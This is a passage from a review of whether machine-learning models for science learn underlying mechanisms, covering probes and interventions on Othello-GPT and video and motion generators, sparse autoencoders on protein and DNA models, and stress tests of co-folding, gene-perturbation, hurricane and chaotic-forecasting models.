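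Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. Afterwards, the planet's speed and distance from its sun were harder to read from the most altered parts of the network, but the planet's mass was not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. This is a fair criticism of the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, but it doesn't apply to the fine-tuning behind the five strange formulas, which used suns of different masses.

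Their own evidence for Newton's law is incomplete. The best formula from symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover term made of sines. This is much closer to Newton's law than the formulas from the fine-tuned network, but it doesn't include the product of the masses.

They also found that fine-tuning made one network look better than it was. The network, trained on simulated supernovae, predicted their development badly, and a linear probe on its activity estimated the energy of the gas with an average error of 140 percent. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 18 percent, apparently by training the network to do the new task instead of revealing what it had already learned.

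The linear probe is better for testing whether a network contains information about forces, while fine-tuning shows the performance scientists will get if they adapt the network in the usual way. The experiments suggest that scientists with little data for a new task should also try training a small readout on the unchanged network, especially if their examples cover only a narrow range of conditions.

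### Building Newton's laws into the network

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but their network had much more physics built in. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, consisting of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their graph network represents each body as a point and each of the 465 pairs of bodies as a link. A small neural network calculates a force for each link from an adjustable number for each body and the distance and direction between the two bodies.

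The researchers fixed the remaining steps in advance. The forces on the two bodies in a pair are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The program adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by the body's adjustable number to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, with the adjustable number as the mass. The researchers also rotated the whole system at random during training so that the network would not learn a law that depended on direction. Training then only had to find one function for the force between two bodies and 30 masses relative to the Sun's.

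The researchers ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of this function. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. When they put the formula back into the simulator and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from about 9 percent to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

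The masses that remained hard to estimate belonged to bodies with little influence on the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. These masses are "unidentifiable", as Lemos and colleagues put it, for the same reason that a light planet's path isn't enough to work out the force on it. The researchers could estimate most of the other masses because real planets and moons pull on one another, unlike the planets in the transformer's training data.

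*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts this success with the transformer's failure and concludes that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". But the comparison doesn't show that a graph network would discover mechanics by itself. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover the law only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space is the same in every direction. Liu and colleagues assumed much less, but they studied a simpler world.

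In a science without established laws, researchers would have to guess which assumptions to build in. Good guesses can greatly reduce the data a network needs and help it extrapolate. But *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* warns that assumptions that are too rigid can hide the effect researchers hope to discover. For example, a network that always made forces equal and opposite could never reveal a system in which they were not.

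## Studies of what models represent inside

The tests on street maps, board games and orbits relied mostly on the network's answers. Researchers can also look for a model of the domain in a network's internal activity. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. To look for the counter on the row of five squares, a researcher would record these numbers after many lists of moves and train a probe to predict the square from them. The probe should work on new lists of moves, and it should work much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, because even an untrained network's activity contains some information about the input.

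Most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks made little use of the board state that a probe could read from them. To test whether a network uses what the probe finds, the researcher would also need to intervene, for example by replacing the internal pattern for square 2 with the pattern for square 5. A network that relies on the pattern should then stop allowing moves to the right.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

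In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves without giving it any information about the board or the rules. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Vafa and colleagues later tested both networks for compression and distinction.

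The probes had to classify each square as empty, black or white. On the random-game version, linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong about 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with more than 25 percent when it probed an untrained transformer. For the championship version, the lowest error was 9.4 percent.

The researchers then changed the internal board by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output for a chosen square changed. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most likely moves. Each wrong move counted as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. The average was 0.12 errors per case, so the network's top moves included an illegal one in at most 6 percent of cases. If its predictions had not changed, the average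 would have been 2.68. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, but the probes had been trained to predict its colour. If +1 stands for a piece owned by that player and −1 for an opponent's piece, and +1 stands for black to move and −1 for white to move, the piece's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them. When they trained linear probes to predict "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

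This also made the intervention much simpler. To change the owner of a piece, they added a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity at each layer. The simpler method averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the more complicated one.

### Many small rules for one board

A later analysis of the same network, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), came from a training programme for researchers that Nanda mentored. It describes many independent rules that each update a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule changes the ownership of nearby pieces in that row. The network has to learn similar rules separately for other parts of the board. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there isn't one.

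This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because the rules explain how the network works out the board and the interventions show that it uses the result. Many local rules can together produce an almost perfect board, but a rare position may need a rule that the network never learned, and nothing it learned about the eight existing rows would enable it to play on a ninth. A person who extracted these rules would get a long list of special cases instead of the rulebook's short instruction to flip any line of the opponent's pieces that you have enclosed.

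The network doesn't always need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet changing the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

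Other language models also develop the board representation found in the small transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The models' internal features for the board were very similar, and the researchers could match these features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without using labelled examples.

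### Physics in video generators

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether video generators represent the laws of physics internally, even though their videos often break those laws. They studied three diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models work on a compressed form of the video, and a separate network converts between this form and the picture.

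To get the models' internal activity for real test videos rather than ones the models had generated, the researchers ran the generation process backwards, from finished video to noise, in 100 steps. The videos came from two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. For every layer and step, the researchers trained a linear probe to decide whether a video showed a possible event.

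Halfway through the process, probes on WAN-1.3B, the best of the three models, classified an average of 81.27 percent of videos correctly across its layers. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 71.36 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta trained to predict missing parts of videos and that researchers often call a world model. Probes could also recover a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators, and its starting velocity with an *R*² between 0.88 and 0.99.

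Linear probes on the compressed videos did no better than guessing, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generators construct the physical information themselves. But the result depends heavily on the method. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, accuracy on WAN-1.3B fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the recovered noise still reproduced the videos well.

Their interventions are also much weaker evidence than those on Othello-GPT. They added random noise to one layer at a time and used their own probes to judge whether the resulting video looked less plausible. In WAN-1.3B, noise in the first nine layers had the largest effect, while the probes worked best at a much later layer. This shows that damaging early layers affects the probes' plausibility scores, but not that the model uses the signal the probes read. Showing that would require changing, say, the represented speed of a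 ball and getting a video in which the ball moves at the new speed.

### Whether the information was already in the input

The claim that the generators construct this information has since run into a serious objection from Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. When Esmati and colleagues ran the process backwards, the model calculated each layer's activity from the compressed video and the text prompt alone. Calculation cannot add information about whether an event is possible, so

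information in a layer ≤ information in the compressed video and prompt

A layer can make information easier to read without adding any. For example, the product of 37 and 43 contains no information that the two numbers don't, but 1,591 is much more useful to a probe that can only add.

Ghorbani found that a linear probe could detect impossible events in compressed videos when it received the absolute values of changes in the compressed form. Suppose a number in that form rises by 1 when an object appears in one video and falls by 1 when an object vanishes in another. Any weight on this change that raises the first video's score for "impossible" lowers the second's. The absolute change is 1 in both cases, so the probe can use it to detect both events. Using the absolute changes in each part of a four-by-four grid, along with the original values, Ghorbani's probe picked the possible video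 from a pair 79.6 percent of the time. Every linear readout without the absolute changes scored between 50 and 55 percent.

This refutes the argument that the information was missing from the input, but the generators may still make that information much easier to use. Ghorbani's probe judged single videos correctly only 62 percent of the time. The 81 percent for WAN-1.3B is an average over two benchmarks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

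In the main experiment, Ghorbani tested whether models that generate human movement contain physical information that their output doesn't reveal. These are diffusion models too, and at every step they produce an estimate of the finished movement. Ghorbani recorded thousands of movements and tried to predict the physics of each finished one from either the estimate or the model's internal activity. One of the targets was balance, meaning how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, is from the edge of the area supported by the feet. A fifth of the way through the process, the results for one model were:

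| Information used to predict final balance | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Balance calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 |
| Internal activity, linear probe | 0.850 |
| Internal activity, best tuned probe | 0.863 |
| Estimate, best tuned probe | 0.889 |
| Both, best tuned probe | 0.889 |

The internal activity's advantage over the estimate in the first two rows, which suggests that the model has hidden knowledge of balance, disappears when the estimate gets an equally good probe. Adding the internal activity to the estimate then does not improve the result. To check that the method could detect an improvement, Ghorbani planted a weak artificial signal in the internal activity, and the method detected it.

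Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge and found one clear case. Early in the process, internal activity improved predictions of how fast a jumping body would fall, raising *R*² from 0.35 to 0.43. By 60 percent of the way through, the gain was at most 0.02, because the estimate alone predicted the speed nearly as well.

The same caution applies to the probe that read gravitational forces from an orbit network. Internò and colleagues compared it with a linear probe on the raw positions, but a linear probe can't do the multiplication and division needed to calculate a force from positions. Their result shows that the network made the force easier to read, which is useful to a scientist, but a more flexible probe on the positions might have done as well.

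### Steering simulations and comparing scientific models

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) also intervened on a model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They recorded the model's activity for simulations with and without a physical feature, such as vortices in a fluid, and subtracted one set of activity from the other to get a direction for the feature. Adding this direction to the model's activity during a prediction could introduce the feature, and subtracting it could remove it. This is closer to the Othello experiments than adding noise is, because the researchers specified in advance what should change. But a fluid that gains a plausible vortex may still break a conservation law, so the physics needs a separate check.

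Another approach is to compare models. If networks with different designs and training data represent molecules in similar ways, those representations may reflect something about matter itself. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On inputs like those in their training data, the models that performed best had similar representations, while weaker models differed from them and from one another. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information.

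The second result matters more for discovery, because new kinds of structure are often what scientists want to study. It also shows that agreement between models is by itself poor evidence of truth, since the models may share training data or all fail in the same way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a quantity that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without choosing them first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of internal activity, **x**, as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

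**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant list, each **d** is a pattern in the dictionary and each *f* is the strength of that pattern, which is zero or positive. Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one input. A layer with 1,000 numbers might have a dictionary of 10,000 patterns, with 50 active at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a pattern most strongly and try to work out what those inputs have in common. The method is useful because a single number in a layer often responds to several unrelated things.

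In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that clearly matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules, compared with up to 46 of a layer's original units. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) did similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They found features that mark the boundaries of the protein-coding parts of genes, and one that responds to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes.

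Biologists already knew the concepts behind most of these features and used existing databases to identify them, so finding the features revealed new facts only about the models. A feature can still lead to new knowledge about a particular protein. If it nearly always marks a certain kind of binding site, and it is active on a protein with no such site recorded in the database, biologists have good reason to look for one. This requires only that the feature be reliable, so it could work even if the model's other representations of proteins contradicted one another.

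The results are less encouraging for models of gene activity in single cells. Posner and colleagues cite a study of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, which found that their internal connections between genes reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Two genes may be active together because a third controls both, in which case switching off one of the two would not affect the other. A biologist who treated those connections as causal could therefore choose the wrong genes to switch off.

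### From a model's features to new knowledge

Early in 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Prima Mente, which builds models of biological data, reported a possible new marker for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente's model could detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. When the researchers examined what the model relied on, they found that fragment length was especially important. They then built a simpler classifier based on length and tested it on a separate group of patients.

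The separate group is an external check, since researchers can measure the length of a DNA fragment without the model. For the same reason, the finding doesn't depend on the model having a coherent account of Alzheimer's disease. The difference in fragment length is still unexplained. It could come from the disease or from something that accompanies it, such as age or how a clinic stores its blood samples. Larger groups from more clinics would help distinguish these causes.

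Chess provides an unusual test of whether people can learn something new from a model. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for concepts, meaning directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another network and that were uncommon in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

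The study was small, and the players may have improved partly through practice. The check was also less independent than the one for the Alzheimer's marker, because the correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. AlphaZero's record against other programs is a good reason to trust its moves, but scientific models seldom have such a record on the questions where scientists most want help. As with DNA fragments, the researchers needed to understand only part of the model, because a grandmaster can learn one idea without an account of everything AlphaZero computes.

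### What a search can miss

The history of Othello-GPT shows how easily researchers can miss something in a model by looking for it in the wrong terms. The researchers who studied it knew the game, so they could keep looking until they found how the model represented the board. A scientist who fails to find a quantity in a model of an unfamiliar system can't easily tell whether the model lacks it or represents it in another way.

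Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem but don't remove it, since people still have to interpret the features. Features that match known concepts are the easiest to label but the least likely to be discoveries. A feature that matches nothing known may correspond to unknown biology, to a quirk of the training data or to an accident of how the autoencoder divided up the model's activity. Only an experiment outside the model can show which.

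Small samples can also reverse a result. In Ghorbani's pilot study, which used 64 text prompts, balance calculated directly from the model's estimate did better than a linear probe on the model's internal activity, but the probe did better with 250 prompts. Many scientific datasets are closer in size to the pilot.

Confirming that a whole world model is coherent would take far more than finding useful parts, because any unexamined part could contain a contradiction. In June 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates*. That December, the team acknowledged in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written by Jack Lindsey, that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Nanda's team has also changed course, moving towards tasks on which researchers can test whether their methods work, as Nanda describes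 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A biologist with a candidate marker already has such a task, but nobody yet has a comparable test for whether everything a large protein model has learned is coherent.

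## Stress tests of models built for science

Researchers who can't confirm that a scientific model is coherent by examining its internals can still test its behavior. They take a model that predicts well and test it on cases where knowledge of the mechanism would lead to a different answer than memory of similar examples. They might disable the cause of an effect while leaving everything else familiar, remove a whole class of events from the training data, or compare the model with a simple program that could not contain the mechanism.

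A network can fail a stress test even if it has a world model, because its input may not show the change that matters or its output format may not allow the right answer. It may also pass without a world model if the test cases resemble the training data in a way nobody measured.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a pocket in a protein. Biologists call such a molecule a ligand. A co-folding model, such as AlphaFold 3, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure and predicts where the atoms of both are. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and measured atoms is below 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For example, if three atoms are off by 1, 1 and 3 ångströms, the root-mean-square distance is √(11/3), or about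 1.9 ångströms, so the prediction counts as correct.

AlphaFold 3 passed about 81 percent of the time on a standard benchmark, against 38 percent for the best earlier method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such models would notice if a pocket could no longer hold its ligand. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways, and gave the altered sequences to four co-folding models. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket:

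| CDK2 pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | all close to the measured position |
| Side chains removed | 42% | ATP in essentially the same position |
| Filled with bulky side chains | 0% | some movement, but still biased towards the pocket |
| Side chains replaced with dissimilar ones | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

The second row is weak evidence against the models. Removing the side chains leaves an open space where ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and the simulated ATP stayed there 42 percent of the time. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, because some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

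CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, a drug-like molecule bound to the enzyme MEK1. Three of the four models still left the ligand almost where it had been. They also altered the pockets in 285 other complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. With each type of change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

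This may be partly because most co-folding models search databases for natural relatives of a protein and use them to predict its structure. Changing 11 of about 300 amino acids hardly changes which relatives the search finds. A model could therefore have learned something about how atoms attract and repel one another and still give more weight to the relatives.

The researchers also altered the ligand by adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its pocket. In the simulations, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group, but only 6 percent with two. Boltz-1 still placed the molecule near the pocket with every possible methyl group attached. Chai-1 removed it from the pocket after the first. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but their own simulations suggest that it came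 one methyl group too early. A model that moves a ligand when its chemistry changes is therefore not necessarily calculating the physics correctly.

### Proteins with many mutations

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested much larger changes. The study replaced between 5 and 70 percent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, using substitutions likely to ruin the structure, such as a large polar amino acid in place of a small oily one. With 40 percent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for proteins made of a single chain. With 20 percent replaced, its average confidence score was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

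Nobody has made most of these mutated proteins, so their real structures are unknown. Natural proteins can also share a fold while differing in most of their amino acids, though evolution has eliminated differences that would destroy the fold. The more convincing cases are 15 proteins that laboratories had already found to switch folds when mutated at certain positions. Feldman and colleagues changed the amino acids at those positions, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold.

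ESMFold, which doesn't look up a protein's relatives, changed its predictions much sooner. This fits the explanation that the relatives keep AlphaFold 3's predictions from changing, but it doesn't show that ESMFold's new structures are right. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with measured structures of mutated proteins and finds that both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 have limited accuracy, particularly for single mutations that change the structure a lot.

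### Similarity to the training data

Altered proteins are artificial, so tests on them leave open whether the same weakness affects real drug research. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 measured complexes published after the training data cutoff for four models. They scored each complex's similarity to the closest training example by multiplying the share of the pocket that the two have in common by the overlap between their ligands. If 80 percent of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by half, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 out of 100.

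All four models did worse as similarity fell. To check whether unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the researchers also tested a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physical rules to search for the position where a ligand fits best. Given the protein's measured shape, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. Having that shape is an unrealistic advantage, because nobody has it before the experiment, but the result shows that the unfamiliar complexes were not unusually difficult physically.

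Another baseline copied the ligand's position from the closest training example and adjusted it slightly to avoid collisions. On familiar complexes, it came close to AlphaFold 3 when the researchers judged only the ligand's position. In the benchmark that established the reputation of co-folding models, 87 percent of the complexes had a similarity above 50. Much of the models' success on it may therefore have required little more than copying well from training examples.

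Škrinjar and colleagues then tested two possible remedies. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of data than Boltz-1, with more than 25,000 additional database entries. More of the test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but it did no better on those that still didn't. Boltz-1x adds physical rules that steer the atoms while the model generates a structure. The rules removed most of the overlapping atoms and other impossible shapes, but accuracy depended just as much on similarity to the training data. Such rules may make a wrong prediction more likely to mislead a chemist, because they remove the obvious signs of error.

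Newer systems can improve on these results. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reported in February that its newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in the same collection. IsoDDE also found a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon that researchers had only recently discovered by experiment. This is good evidence of better generalisation, but a system could improve on unfamiliar complexes and still leave a ligand in a blocked pocket.

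### New ligands for a familiar protein

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the older models. In a search for antiviral drugs, the team had measured the structures of hundreds of new molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They tested three co-folding models on 489 of these structures, all unpublished when the models were trained. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the molecules correctly and Boltz-2 placed 53 percent, compared with 40 percent for a docking program that used one fixed shape of the protein. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on molecules unlike any in its training data as on the others.

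This is consistent with the larger study. All 489 ligands bind in the same pocket, and up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other molecules were public before the training cutoffs. The models had to place new molecules in a pocket that was common in their training data, which is also what a drug company needs them to do once a project is under way.

The models did badly when the protein itself changed shape. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed every one. It found only four of 19 cases in which part of the protein's backbone had flipped, and predicted eight flips that had not happened. Its predictions would have been useful to a chemist who wanted to know roughly where a ligand sits, but not to one designing a drug to hold the loop open.

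### How often a protein changes shape

Proteins move between several shapes, and the share of time they spend in each can determine what they do. A co-folding model starts from random noise, so repeated runs can produce different shapes. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) compares how often each shape appears in Boltz-2's output with results from experiments and physical calculations.

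The difficulty is that a shape with a probability of 0.0025 percent appears only once in 40,000 runs on average. Hasyim's method changes part of the noise behind an existing structure, generates a new structure from it and decides whether to keep the new one. A penalty, *V*, discourages shapes that have already appeared often. The program accepts a move from a shape with penalty *V*₁ to one with penalty *V*₂ with probability

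min(1, *e*^(*V*₁ − *V*₂))

It therefore visits rare shapes much more often than Boltz-2 would. Hasyim then multiplies the count for each shape by *e*^*V* to recover the probability that Boltz-2 gives that shape.

Chignolin, a tiny protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45 percent of the time in experiments. Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving the folded shape, about 18,000 times too low. One might expect this from a model trained mainly on crystal structures, which show proteins in their most stable shapes.

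The results for EF-Tu, a protein that helps bacteria build other proteins, were more mixed. EF-Tu opens when it holds a molecule called GDP, but Boltz-2 almost always predicted the closed shape. Without GDP, the model produced a rare half-open shape that was not in its training data. This shape was stable in calculations with one standard set of physical rules but not clearly stable with another, although the energy curve bent at the same point. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics as well as memorising structures. A laboratory could test the half-open shape, but the model's estimates of how often EF-Tu opens are badly wrong.

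### Switching genes on and off

Biologists can increase or reduce the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Testing every pair of human genes this way would take about 200 million experiments, so a model that could predict the results would be valuable. Several foundation models, trained on measurements from millions of cells, are meant to make such predictions.

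Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of them and two other neural networks. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The networks learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other half.

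The main baseline simply added the two single effects, on a logarithmic scale:

predicted change for A and B = change for A + change for B

If gene A doubles another gene's activity and gene B quadruples it, the changes are 1 and 2 on a log2 scale. The baseline adds these to predict 3, or eight times the original activity. It uses no data on pairs and can't represent any interaction between genes, yet all seven networks had larger errors.

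A biologist would test pairs of genes mainly to find interactions, the cases where this sum is wrong. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 measured responses, or about 4 percent. None of the networks was better at finding them than a program that always predicted no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

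The researchers also tested the networks' predictions for altering single genes that were not altered in the training data. They compared the networks with two baselines, the average response to all the gene alterations in the training data and a linear model that describes each gene with ten numbers and links them through a table of 100 adjustable weights. No network consistently beat either baseline. The linear model improved when the researchers added data from similar experiments on another type of cell, and this version consistently beat all the other models. Data from experiments that altered genes helped far more than data on millions of undisturbed cells, as one would expect if the missing knowledge is about causes.

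### Disputes over the scores

Miller and colleagues reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that these failures come largely from the scoring methods. Altering one gene may change only a few others, so an average over all genes can reward a model for predicting almost no change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 2 units each. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 20 × 2²/1,000 = 0.08. A model that identifies all 20 changes but is off by 0.3 on every gene has an error of 0.09, so it scores worse even though most biologists would prefer it.

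Training on the same kind of error pushes networks towards predicting an average response. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that these networks improve when training gives more weight to the genes that respond. Another common score compares treated cells with untreated ones. If every treatment stresses the cells in the same way, a model can score well by predicting that stress, without any information about the particular gene. Researchers can remove this advantage by comparing each treatment with the average treatment instead, according to slides from EMBL (2025), the laboratory where Huber works.

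These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they aren't evidence in favor of the large models. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes another flaw that can make predictions look too precise. Many models produce one prediction for each altered gene, while the experiment measures many cells. Evaluation programs often copy the prediction once per cell and treat the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. A statistic of 0.5, which is not significant, becomes 3.8, which would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 tests.

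The researchers compared six prediction methods and two simple averages on six datasets. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, performed best when it used existing descriptions of what each gene does. It came second when it used a foundation model's numerical descriptions of genes instead. The foundation model had therefore learned something useful, though it helped less than the knowledge biologists had already written down.

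Other tests help explain why the models can seem better than they are. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) finds that they reproduce overall gene activity well after a cell is altered, but predict the changes in activity only modestly. Most genes hardly respond, so a model can match the overall pattern by describing a normal cell. In a benchmark described in *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), three models performed close to chance at working backwards from a cell's response to the gene that caused it, which scientists often need to do when looking for a drug target.

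*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether the large models beat simple ones. The models' failure to find interactions is harder to dismiss than their average errors, because interactions are the few responses that a simple sum gets wrong.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in the data

Weather models have a similar problem with extreme storms. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on data with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. They then tested these versions on Category 5 storms, which have sustained winds of at least 252 kilometres per hour, and compared the results with those of a version trained on the full data.

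The network trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms because it failed to extrapolate from weaker ones. A forecaster who checked only its global accuracy would not have known that it would underestimate the strongest storms, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the network could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill. It had apparently learned something from storms elsewhere that also applied in that basin, rather than only memorizing local weather. This does not show that it can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

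Google DeepMind's hurricane model has meanwhile been very successful in daily use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, September 2026) reports that, as of September 6, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths in the 2026 season were up to 30 percent more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It did about as well as the center at predicting storms' strength. According to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026), the center now ranks the model among its best tools.

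The two results are compatible. Decades of weather records contain many Category 5 storms, so a model trained on the full record doesn't have to extrapolate in the way Sun and colleagues tested. Their experiment matters more for forecasting a storm stronger than any on record, or for estimating how often such storms will occur in a warmer climate.

### Forecasting by copying

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points eventually lead to very different results. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested foundation models that forecast such systems from a short record of their past behaviour. They compared the models with a program that finds the earlier stretch of the record most like the latest one and copies what came next.

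A standard example of chaos is the rule that turns a number *x* into 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088 and 0.321. The last number is closest to the first, so a copying program repeats the sequence from there:

| Steps ahead | Copied forecast | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.448 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.005 |
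| 4 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.166 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.554 | 0.233 |

The forecast is fairly good for several steps, though the program has no information about the rule. A longer record would help because it would probably contain a closer match. In a system with a single changing number, like this one, doubling the record roughly halves the distance to the best match. With three independent numbers, halving that distance takes about eight times as much data.

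Zhang and Gilpin found that simple copying beat leading foundation models on a wide range of chaotic systems while using a tiny fraction of the computing power, and that the foundation models often seemed to be copying too. Language models learn to continue repeated passages of text in much the same way, which may be why models designed for text can forecast physical systems.

A scientist who needed only a short forecast would lose little by using a model that copies from the old record, but the model could fail if conditions changed. For example, if the 4 in the rule became 3.5, the sequence would settle into a repeating cycle of four numbers. Someone who knew the rule could calculate those numbers in advance, but the old record contains no such cycle for the model to copy.

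### More data, more physics and warning signs

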